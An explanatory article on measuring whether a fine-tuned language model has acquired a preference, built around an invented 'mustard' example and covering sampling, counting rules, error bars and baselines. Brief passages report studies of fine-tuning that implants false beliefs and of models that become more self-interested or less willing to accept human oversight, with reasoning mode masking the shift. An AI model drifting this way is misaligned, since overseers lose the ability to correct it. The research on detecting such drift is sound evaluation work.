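# Measuring whether a fine-tuned model prefers a target answer

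## What the test is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller body of text to change how it behaves. The intended change may be a preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices between investments then matched those levels closely. In other cases, a researcher suspects that a model has acquired a preference nobody intended. The usual check in both cases is to put questions to the model and count how often it gives one particular answer, or picks that answer from a list. The count is easy to get, but interpreting it correctly takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

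### From scores to words

Models read and write text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats.

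Temperature changes how often a model gives an answer, even though the model's scores stay the same. Suppose that after the question "Name a condiment" only three tokens have any real chance, with scores of 3 for ketchup, 2 for mustard and 1 for mayonnaise. The model answers "mustard" 24% of the time at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 0.5 and 31% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so it never answers "mustard". At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely and the output turns to gibberish.

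The same thing happens in real models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word members of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses. Several models whose answers looked unusual at temperature 1 lost most of that difference from other models at temperature 0. Their answers had differed largely because they sampled widely, and much less because they ranked different words first.

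### Base models, tuned models and adapters

Training on raw text alone produces a base model, which only continues text, so it can't be asked for advice but will finish a sentence that gives advice. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested the base version of Tulu 3, an openly published model. Given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

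An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer questions, first on example conversations and then, usually, on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. This training can itself shift a model's preferences, including its preferences among sauces. When OLMo 3 7B, another open model, had to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5% in the base version to 27% after the example conversations and 67% after the paired answers, while ketchup's fell from 72% to 6%. Brand recommendations also changed at the paired-answer stage, but when Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo's pairs, the better answer named one of the newly recommended brands only three times. Reading the training data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

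The models tested here have had further training, often through a low-rank adapter. A network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing each original matrix W₀ and adding to it the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Only A and B change during training. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas A and B at rank 16 (16 rows in A, 16 columns in B) together hold about 131,000. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a variant, still describes the standard method in the same terms.

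LoRA became popular because it saves memory, but it is also useful for testing preferences. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves identically to the original when training begins, and subtracting BA from the adapted weights afterwards restores the original. A researcher can therefore ask the model the same question with and without its adapter, knowing that nothing else differs.

### The mustard model

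In an invented example, someone uses a low-rank adapter to fine-tune an ordinary instruction-tuned model on a few thousand posts from a forum of mustard lovers, then asks the model about condiments. The target answer, meaning the answer that the training may have taught the model to prefer, is "mustard".

Parikh's census includes the prompt "Name a condiment". The models' most common answer was ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard. This makes mustard an awkward answer to test for, because anything that makes a model slightly less likely to answer "ketchup", including damage that has nothing to do with mustard, will probably make it answer "mustard" more often.

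If a fine-tuned model answers "mustard" much more often than before, the test is meant to show whether it has acquired a preference for that answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, so an acquired preference would be such a disposition produced by fine-tuning. To make this testable, we define an acquired preference as a change in the model's answers that is specific to the target, appears on questions unlike the training text, and persists when the format changes.

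The test needs to check specificity because fine-tuning changes many answers at once. If relish, horseradish and mayonnaise have all become more likely along with mustard, the model may only have moved away from ketchup, or towards talking about food in general. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, report a more specific result. They trained adapters for ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions used to train each adapter reflected a single belief about oneself: worthless, unlovable, incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each item of a questionnaire then had six possible replies, one per belief, and the reply to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. On kinds of question absent from the training, the share of choices going to the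 trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points. A generally gloomier or sunnier tone would explain some of that rise, but among choices with the same tone as the training, the trained belief took 46 to 52%, compared with the 33% expected from an even split over three beliefs. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised "worthless" by more than it raised "unlovable" (13.7 points against 9.5).

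The test asks unfamiliar questions because a model can reproduce what it read without using it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Believe It or Not* when they implanted false facts, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and then asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models fine-tuned on many varied documents applied most of the false facts in such tasks, while models whose weights the researchers had edited directly, fact by fact, mostly did not. Equivalent tasks for mustard would be writing a picnic shopping list or picking one jar as a gift, if the forum posts never discussed either.

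Wu and colleagues found that none of their 576 questionnaire replies appeared word for word in the training data. Even so, in the model where they broke the result down by similarity, the third of items whose replies most resembled that data shifted by 39 points, and the least similar third shifted by 15. The shift persists when the resemblance is weaker, but resemblance inflates it, so a researcher who tests only with near-copies of the forum posts will overestimate the effect.

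Changing the format of the question helps avoid mistaking a habit tied to one kind of prompt for a preference. In one case from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether that model "believed" the law depends on which of the two prompts is used. An effect can weaken across formats and still count, though. When Wu and colleagues replaced the instructions used in training with a standard assistant prompt, or with none, the shift kept between 44% and 88% of its size and still favoured the trained belief. There is no agreed threshold for how much has to remain. A mustard effect that halves when the question moves from a chat to a form still seems worth calling a preference, unlike one that vanishes, but cases in between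 are a judgement call.

The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants mustard, or wants anything at all. Wang and colleagues likewise use "preference" descriptively and take no position on experience or moral status. Their experiments, however, require the model to carry out the task it chooses. A question about condiments can't require this, because naming a condiment leaves the model with no task to carry out. The closest equivalent would be to let the model choose between writing a mustard recipe and a ketchup recipe, then have it write the one it chose.

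### Other ways to get "mustard"

The forum posts may have taught the model that mustard is common, and nothing more. A question that asks it to name a condiment asks what comes to mind, and the model answers accordingly. Across 102 models and 42 product categories, Parikh found that the brand models most often pick when recommending differs from the brand they most often name in 26 categories. Asked to name a running shoe brand they answer Nike, and asked to recommend one they answer Brooks. A mustard model of this kind would name mustard as a condiment and go on putting ketchup on its imaginary burger as often as before. (Common here means typical of its category, which is a different thing from being a frequent word. In the census the leading answer was the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories.)

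Training can also make a model more likely to use a word where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on single unusual texts, one of which linked the colour vermilion to joy. Afterwards the model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". They measure priming by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging that ratio over prompts that share a theme but have no logical connection with the text. In the mustard example, a primed model would answer "mustard" when asked what colour a sofa is.

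Priming is probably the hardest of the look-alikes to rule out, because it can pass the first two conditions by producing a gain that belongs to one word and appears on new questions. A reversed question helps, such as asking the model which condiment it could do without. A model that prefers mustard should then answer "mustard" less often than before, while a primed model should answer it more often. Wu and colleagues' result is less certain here. For one of their models, they subtracted from each reply's score the score the same reply got after a neutral stem, a prompt with no relevant question. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They take this to mean that the belief had become largely independent of the situation, but the result fits about as well with certain phrases having become more likely everywhere.

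Repeating a training sentence is a simpler effect. If dozens of forum members sign off with "Life is short, pass the mustard", a model trained on their posts will complete "Life is short, pass the" with "mustard", and it would do the same with a sign-off on any other subject. Sun and colleagues call this memorization and measure it separately from priming, using the same ratio of probabilities but taking it after the original training passage. Questions unlike the training text are usually enough to expose it.

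A model that is indifferent between two options will still pick one in a forced choice. If the options are mustard and mayonnaise and mustard's score is ahead by 0.01, the probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%, so the model is practically indifferent. At temperature 0, however, it answers "mustard" fifty times out of fifty. The small lead may also come from mustard's position in the menu rather than from mustard itself. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu can change the value a model attaches to it, and that this instability changes the actual choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

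For this reason Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a preference by how far the probability of choosing an option is from one half, after correcting for the option's position. A test can also let the model answer without picking either option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that uses moral dilemmas with two possible actions and adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends". The researchers left those answers out when ranking the model's preferences and reported their share separately. If the same two answers were added here, a mustard model with no preference between mustard and mayonnaise could choose one of them.

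## Counting target answers to open questions

The most direct way to test the mustard model is to ask it about condiments without mentioning mustard. A researcher writes a set of questions, collects several replies to each, reduces every reply to one answer, and calculates the target rate, which is the share of replies that give the target answer. The same calculation on the model without its adapter gives the starting rate. The shift is the target rate minus the starting rate. Some choices in this procedure can change the shift by as much as the fine-tuning does.

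### Writing the questions

An open question lets the model answer in its own words instead of picking from a list. Examples are "Name a condiment", "What should I put on a cheese sandwich?" and "I have room for one jar in my picnic basket. What should it be?" The question must not contain the word "mustard", because models tend to reuse words from the prompt. It also shouldn't describe mustard so closely that nothing else fits. If someone asks for the yellow condiment that goes on hot dogs, nearly every model will answer "mustard" before any fine-tuning, so the rate can hardly rise.

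The questions should differ in more than their wording. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmful advice had made two open models more self-interested or less willing to accept human oversight. For each trait, Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan counted all six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence, because a model's answers to them tend to be correlated. By the same reasoning, "Name a condiment" and "Give me the name of a condiment" count as one question.

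Some questions will show a move towards mustard by chance, so trying a hundred and keeping only the ones that show it is misleading. Kaplan faced a version of this problem, having picked the two traits because they showed the clearest shifts in an earlier run over seven. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for both traits and reported only the results from those.

Each question then goes to the model several times, each time in a fresh conversation so that one reply can't influence the next. Temperature and other settings have to be the same before and after fine-tuning. For models that can write out reasoning before they answer, this includes the reasoning setting. When Kaplan fine-tuned such a model on medical advice, its answers with reasoning switched on looked like those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched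 off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A mustard count taken only with reasoning on could miss a similar shift.

### Reducing a reply to an answer

The One-Word Census, which supplied the condiment figures above, is a good template for this step because its design makes the step almost mechanical. Parikh ran 96 prompts eight times each on 105 models, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that often precede a conversation). Every prompt ended with "Reply with one word only." Software then converted each reply to lower case, removed punctuation and emoji, and kept the last word, so that "A common color is blue." became "blue". It merged plurals with singulars, and a hand-checked table merged variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Replies of more than 15 words, bare acknowledgements, single letters and stray formatting codes counted as failures.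 After that, two replies counted as the same answer only if they matched exactly.

Exact matching needs no second model to judge the replies, and it keeps style out of the count. In a pilot, Parikh compared longer replies by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. By this measure, ernie-4.5 had the most unusual content of any model, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. Its one-word answers were more conventional than most. A model fine-tuned on forum posts will probably write differently from the original, so a measure that mixes style with content would be a poor way to test it.

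The full design called for 80,640 replies. Parikh collected 78,708, mainly because some models had become unavailable before the list of prompts grew to its final length. Of the replies collected, 78,348 (99.5%) contained a valid answer. Only 0.3% of the answers came from replies of several words, so the last-word rule rarely affected an answer. It would do worse on a wordier model, recording "Mustard, obviously" as "obviously", "Anything but mustard" as "mustard", and both soy sauce and hot sauce as "sauce".

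Failure rates also differed between models, which the overall success rate doesn't show. Half the models had practically no failures, while four failed on more than 5% of their replies, with DeepSeek R1 the highest at 7.8%. If the original model and the fine-tuned one differ this much, the failures alone could produce a small shift, so a researcher should report the failure rate for each.

Asking for one word might change the answer. To check, Parikh repeated the prompts without that instruction and took the first answer each reply committed to. The most common answer stayed the same for trees (oak, with 94% of one-word answers and 95% of longer replies), fruits (apple, 83% and 84%), colours (blue, 81% and 77%) and flowers (rose, 93% and 85%). Names of people were an exception. Picasso led the one-word answers for painters with 59%, but Vincent van Gogh led the longer replies, presumably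 because Picasso is easier to name in one word.

This is reassuring about very common answers across many models, but less so about any one model. Parikh also scored each model by how unusual its answers were, and the two formats' rankings of the models by this score correlated at only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A mustard test concerns one model, so it's worth running the test both with and without the one-word instruction.

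Longer replies need a rule for what counts as the answer. Counting every mention of mustard is risky because a model that writes longer replies after fine-tuning will mention more condiments of every kind. Parikh's rule of counting the first answer the reply commits to is better. Under it, "Ketchup is the classic, but I'd go with mustard" counts as mustard. With thousands of replies, another model usually applies the rule. Kaplan argues that this judge can be imperfect, since any bias that is the same before and after fine-tuning cancels in the comparison. That seems right for such biases, but a judge that misreads forum slang would make more mistakes on the fine-tuned model than on the original. Reading a few dozen replies from each model by hand would catch this.

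### Which replies to count

With the answers in hand, the target rate is

T = (1/K) Σₖ (mₖ / cₖ)

where K is the number of questions, cₖ is the number of counted replies to question k, and mₖ is the number of those that give the target answer. Dividing within each question first gives all questions equal weight, even if some of them received fewer usable replies.

The hard part is deciding what goes into cₖ. Suppose a model gives 100 replies to "What should I put on my sandwich?" Of these, 40 name only ketchup and 15 name only mustard. Another 20 are lists that include mustard, and in 5 of them mustard comes first. Then there are 10 hedges ("It depends on the filling") and 15 refusals ("I'm an AI and don't eat"). The same replies support very different target rates:

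| Counted as mustard | Counted replies | Target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard alone | All 100 | 15% |
| Mustard alone or first in a list | All 100 | 20% |
| Mustard alone | The 55 that name one condiment | 27% |
| Any mention of mustard | All 100 | 35% |
| Any mention of mustard | The 75 that name a condiment | 47% |

Any of these rules could be reasonable for some purpose, but they can give different results when fine-tuning changes the mix of replies. Suppose the original model refuses 800 of 2,000 questions about taste and answers "mustard" in 240 of the other 1,200 replies. After fine-tuning on forum posts in which people always give an opinion, it refuses only 200 times and answers "mustard" in 360 of the other 1,800 replies. Mustard has risen from 12% to 18% of all replies, but it has stayed at 20% of the replies that name a condiment. Fine-tuning has made the model more willing to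 answer, but no more likely to choose mustard when it does. Ketchup's share of all replies would also have risen by half.

Dropping refusals fixes this case, but it can also create a shift where there is none. Suppose half the questions are practical ("What goes on a burger?") and half are personal ("What's your favourite condiment?"). The original model answers "mustard" to 10% of the practical questions and refuses all the personal ones, so its target rate without refusals is 10%. The fine-tuned model still answers "mustard" to 10% of the practical questions, but it also answers the personal ones, with "mustard" 30% of the time, so its target rate is 20%. The 10-point shift comes entirely from the personal questions, for which the original model has no rate to compare against. Comparing only the questions that both models answer removes the shift, but it excludes all the personal questions.

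Researchers handle such replies in different ways. Kaplan keeps hedges in the denominator. When a question offers the model extra resources, only a clear refusal counts as aligned, so a shift from declining to hedging counts as a change. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for travel destinations, converted badly formatted airport names to standard codes where they could, and discarded the rest. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) read the probability of each option directly on two-option dilemmas, because models may refuse or avoid choosing.

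For a mustard test, we suggest fixing the counting rule before looking at any results, then reporting the target rate among all replies and among replies that name a condiment, along with the number of refusals, hedges and lists. If both rates rise by similar amounts and the other three counts hardly change, the shift isn't due to the choice of denominator.

### How uncertain the rate is

A target rate of 20% from 40 questions would have been somewhat different with another 40 questions, or with new replies to the same 40. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these two sources of error.

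Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives the target answer to question k. With n replies to that question, the observed share varies around pₖ with variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n, as it would for n tosses of a weighted coin. Averaging over K questions divides this by K again. The second source is the choice of questions. If they are a random sample of all the questions that the researcher might have asked, and pₖ varies between questions with variance σ², then the average of K of them varies with variance σ²/K. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

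Var(T) ≈ σ²/K + mean[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] / (Kn)

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. For large samples, an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate 95% of the time.

Take 40 questions with 50 replies each and a mean rate of 20%. Someone who treats the 2,000 replies as independent will calculate √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), which is 0.9 percentage points. But the rate probably varies a lot from question to question. If the model answers "mustard" about 6% of the time on thirty questions and 63% of the time on ten questions about hot dogs and pretzels, the mean is 20% and the standard deviation between questions is 25 points. The mean of p(1 − p) is then 0.16 − 0.25² = 0.0975, and the formula gives

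Var(T) ≈ 0.0625/40 + 0.0975/2,000 = 0.00156 + 0.00005 = 0.00161

The standard error is 4.0 points, more than four times the first figure. The 95% interval is about 12% to 28%, instead of the 18% to 22% from the first calculation.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the first term, which doesn't contain n. Ten times as many replies per question would leave the standard error at 4.0 points. Spreading the same 2,000 replies over 200 questions, with ten replies each, would reduce it to 1.9. Survey statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ measures how similar the replies to one question are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses this formula to argue for analysing results by question. In the mustard case ρ is 0.0625/0.16, or 0.39, so the design effect is about 20. The 2,000 replies therefore give about as much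 precision as one reply to each of 100 different questions.

Paraphrases increase the standard error in the same way. If the 40 questions are ten questions in four wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the answers, K is effectively 10 and the standard error is 7.9 points. Miller found a milder case in a mathematics test that contains each problem in several languages, where grouping the translations made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

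The larger standard error is the right one here because an acquired preference has to show up on unfamiliar questions in general, and these 40 are only a sample of them. If only these 40 questions mattered, the standard error of the mustard rate would be 0.7 points, because the choice of questions contributes no error in that case, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

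Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate the second term. In the example, the thirty questions with a rate of 6% would drop to 0% and the ten with a rate of 63% would rise to 100%. The target rate would go from 20% to 25% without any change in the model, and the standard error would grow from 4.0 to 6.8 points because the rates would differ more between questions.

There is some disagreement about whether 40 questions are enough for these calculations. The interval of two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with a large number of questions, and Wang considers it safe above about 100. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, puts the minimum at a few hundred. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws 40 questions at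 random from the original 40, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. It has to draw whole questions with all their replies, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, since drawing single replies would repeat the mistake of treating replies to the same question as independent. The bootstrap doesn't fix a very small sample, because it can't add topics missing from the original 40 questions, such as pretzels.

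### Comparing the same questions before and after

A researcher testing for a preference cares more about the shift than the rate, and can measure the shift more precisely by asking both models the same questions. A hot dog question will draw more mustard answers than a burger question from either model, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. If the original and fine-tuned models answered different sets of 40 questions, and each rate had a standard error of 4.0 points, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 4.0, or 5.7 points, and even a 10-point shift could be due to chance.

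To use this, the researcher subtracts the two rates question by question and calculates the standard error of the 40 differences. Miller shows that this lowers the variance by 2 Cov/K, where Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the two models' rates rise and fall together across questions. If the rates vary by 25 points in both models and correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the shift falls from 5.7 to 2.0 points. The 0.9 correlation is an assumption, but it's plausible for a model with and without a small adapter. It will be lower if the adapter changes the answers to some questions much more than others.

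Pairing also makes extra replies more useful. Subtraction removes most of the large differences between questions, so the randomness of individual replies makes up more of the remaining variation. With 5 replies per question, the standard error of the shift would be 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 for 50 replies. Wang found a similar pattern in real tests. On 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores pairing. This threshold falls to 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 with pairing and many replies per problem. These results come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang notes that they may not carry over to other kinds. We see no reason why condiments should behave differently, but nobody seems to have measured it.

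Some tests yield a single yes or no per question, for instance when each model answers once. The standard method for such pairs is McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the two models agree. Let b be the number of questions where only the fine-tuned model gives the target answer, and c the number where only the original does. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the common form of the test:

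χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The larger this value, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test is safer. If fine-tuning had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so the researcher can calculate directly how often a split this uneven would occur. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, takes this approach.

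Suppose that on 40 questions the fine-tuned model switches to mustard 11 times and away from it 3 times, so the target rate rises by 8/40, or 20 points. The formula gives 49/14 = 3.5, just short of the 3.84 that corresponds to the usual 5% threshold, and the exact version gives a 5.7% probability of a split at least this uneven. A shift of 20 points can thus fail to reach significance when each question has only one reply. With repeated replies, the right analysis uses the question-by-question differences. Matching up 50 replies per question and running McNemar's test on all 2,000 pairs would again treat replies to the same question as independent, and there is no reason to match the first reply from one model with the first from the other.

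An easy way to check the whole procedure is a null test, Kaplan's term for calculating the shift between two sets of replies from the same unchanged model. The shift should be close to zero. With 40 questions and 50 replies to each, chance alone would produce a standard error of 1 point, so a difference of 5 points would mean that something is wrong with the sampling or the counting, such as a setting that changed between the two runs. Passing the test gives little evidence about whether a real shift would appear on other questions, because both sets of replies use the same 40.

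### Training seeds

All of these calculations treat the adapter as fixed, but the adapter itself depends partly on chance. The software fills one of its two matrices with random numbers before training and shuffles the examples during training. A number called the training seed determines both the random numbers and the order of the examples. Another seed would produce a slightly different adapter from the same forum posts, with a slightly different target rate.

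Asking more questions doesn't average out the effect of the training seed. Wang explains that the randomness in a reply to one question is independent of the randomness in a reply to the next, whereas a training seed affects the answers to all questions at once. If an unlucky seed produces an adapter that favors mustard unusually strongly, the effect will probably show on question 400 as well as on question 4. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed on two benchmarks, and on one of them significant differences were more common than expected by chance. The researcher therefore has to train several adapters with different seeds. With S adapters, the variance of the average shift includes the variance between seeds divided by S.

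Wu and colleagues report some figures for their belief adapters that show how much the shift varies between seeds. They used three seeds in four of the ten models. The average shift was 23.3, 22.2 and 20.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and 19.4, 18.9 and 19.2 in Qwen3-8B. These averages vary little, but each covers six adapters, one per belief, and a single adapter probably varies more. If the six vary independently, the Llama figures imply a standard deviation of about 3 points for one adapter. In the mustard test, including this variation would raise the standard error of the shift from 2.0 to 3.6 points with one adapter, or to 2.6 with three.

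Wu and colleagues also report how much their uncertainty grows when they account for variation between adapters. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, choices moved towards the trained belief by 14.4 points on average. A bootstrap over questionnaire items alone gave a 95% interval of 10.5 to 18.5 points. Resampling adapters first and then items gave an interval of 6.7 to 24.6 points, more than twice as wide.

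The interval is wider because the model adopted the six beliefs to different degrees, not because of variation between seeds, since this model had only one. Llama 3.1 8B had three seeds for each belief, or 18 adapters in total, and its interval by the same method was 17.3 to 27.6 points. That is hardly wider than its interval over items alone for one seed, which was 19.0 to 27.6.

A researcher with only one mustard adapter can calculate only the narrower kind of interval. It supports the claim that this particular adapter answers "mustard" more often than the original model does on questions of this sort. To claim that these forum posts reliably have this effect, the researcher would need to train more adapters on them with different seeds. A claim about enthusiasts' forums in general would also require adapters trained on other forums, such as ones for ketchup or relish.

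## What the model answered before fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's target rate means little without the original model's rate. Suppose the mustard model answers "mustard" to 40% of condiment questions. If the original model did so 10% of the time, the forum posts had a large effect. If it did so 45% of the time, they had no effect or a slightly negative one.

Chance, which is 1/N for a list of N options, is a poor substitute for the model's answers before fine-tuning, because models don't pick at random then either. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 50 two-option items about animal welfare for *Assert, don't describe*. In each item, one answer sided with the animals and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B each favoured the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 items, where chance would give 25. A fine-tuned version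 could favour that answer much less often and still score well above chance.

Brazilek and Dunn trained both models on sets of 100 short passages about animals, written with or without some feature, such as emotion words. Since 48 out of 50 answers were already pro-animal before fine-tuning, leaving almost no room for a rise, they mainly used a score that is positive when the model gives the pro-animal answer more probability per token than the alternative. Llama started at 0.77. It scored 0.66 after training on passages with emotion words and 0.49 after training on passages without them. Both sets therefore weakened its preference for the pro-animal answer, as did most of the other sets they tried on Llama. Without the starting score, emotion words would look like a way to produce a pro-animal model, because both later scores are well above zero and the one with emotion words is higher.

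A list of options at least has a chance rate. "Name a condiment" doesn't, because nobody can say how many condiments there are.

### How uneven the starting rates are

The One-Word Census suggests that models often give the same answer to an open question. In 28 of its 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies from all models combined. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. Only a few categories were much more even, such as virtues, where "honesty" was the most common answer at 23%. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

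People's answers are less predictable than the models'. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with a survey in which American students listed examples of each. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. For trees, 31% of the students said "oak" first.

Word frequency is no use for estimating a starting rate, because the leading answer is seldom the most frequent word in its category. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" only 4 out of 828. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. Parikh calculated that a model choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give the leading answer 12% of the time on average, but the real figure was 63%. The more frequent words in a category did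 tend to get more replies, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

The census isn't much better for that purpose, because its rates pool 105 models. Across those models, 83% of the fruit answers were "apple" and about 13% were "mango", but Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" all eight times. A researcher who fine-tuned such a model on posts about mangoes and used 13% as its starting rate would find a large shift that the posts didn't cause.

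### Where in training the unevenness appears

An earlier version of the same model isn't a suitable baseline either. Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B the census questions after each stage of its training. The base model gave the census's leading answer in 23% of its replies. This rose to 54% after the example conversations and 58% after the paired answers, and was 57% after the final stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. Two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, also changed most after the example conversations.

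Part of that step is learning to answer questions. To avoid measuring this, Parikh took about six of the most common answers in each category and checked which one each model gave the highest probability. The OLMo 32B base model already ranked the leading answer first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and the example conversations did not change that figure. The base model therefore already had most of these preferences, and the conversations made it give the preferred answers more consistently.

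Fortier, Chen and West (2026) came to a similar view in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* using a different method. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete metaphors about time, and it produced a wide variety of images. When they began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", which a chat assistant might say, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

Training on example conversations doesn't always have the largest effect, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several lines of Olmo 3 models that share a base but differ in their later training data. The line trained on long written-out reasoning lost more of its variety during training on example conversations, while the ordinary instruction-tuned line had the larger drop during training on paired answers. Individual answers can also depart from the average. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, pesto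 made its biggest gain during training on paired answers. The researcher therefore has to measure the starting rate on the exact version of the model that the adapter was attached to. If that version is a base model, some of the shift may come from learning to answer at all.

### Familiar options in a list

A model can also favor familiar answers when it picks from a list. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12,210 factual questions. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They then built several four-option versions of each question with the same right answer. One version used random wrong options. In a second, the "popular trap", all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. In a third, all three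 were less popular, although the researchers used random options when they had too few unpopular ones.

Abdallah and colleagues tested 22 open models and calculated the correlation between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option. On the 874 questions from one source, the correlation averaged −0.23 with random wrong options, −0.86 in the popular trap and +0.20 in the third version. They take this as strong evidence that models prefer popular options. The −0.86 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so a model that guessed at random would also get a strongly negative correlation. They also report that, on questions the models could answer without options, 99.8% of the errors in the trap went to an option more popular than the right one, but every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the right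 one.

Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it hardly changed for the 22 open models, averaging 42.5% across all the questions with random wrong options, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the third version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous wrong answers can be easy to rule out because they are often less related to the question. Some larger commercial models did show the expected pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the third version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%.

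Another version made "None of the above" the right answer and offered one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. The models chose the popular option 34% of the time, the right answer 11%, and each obscure option 27.5% on average. So the models were biased towards familiar options, but the bias seems moderate. It could be stronger for condiments, where no option is correct and the model has fewer other grounds for choosing.

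In the mustard test, the starting rate depends on the other condiments in the list. The model will probably pick mustard less often against ketchup and mayonnaise than against harissa and chimichurri, although chance is one in three both times. So the list has to stay the same before and after fine-tuning.

### Floors and ceilings

The starting rate also limits how much fine-tuning can increase the rate of the target answer. A model that already answers "oak" 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, however many posts by oak enthusiasts it is trained on. Because of this ceiling effect, Brazilek and Dunn needed a different measure.

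A very low starting rate can also hide a change (a floor effect). If the original model answers "harissa" once in 100,000 replies and fine-tuning makes that answer fifty times as likely, a test with 2,000 replies will contain one "harissa" on average, and often none. Measuring a rate of zero both before and after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the training did nothing.

An experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model answered before. They trained adapters for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics, and then asked for 100 new metaphors per topic. To find the images the model already used most, they trained an adapter on the same data without those five metaphors. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared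 in 48 to 92% of the new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1 to 12%. The model did not adopt food images it had never used, as in "Time is a sandwich". It kept comparing time to a river until the training data contained five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor.

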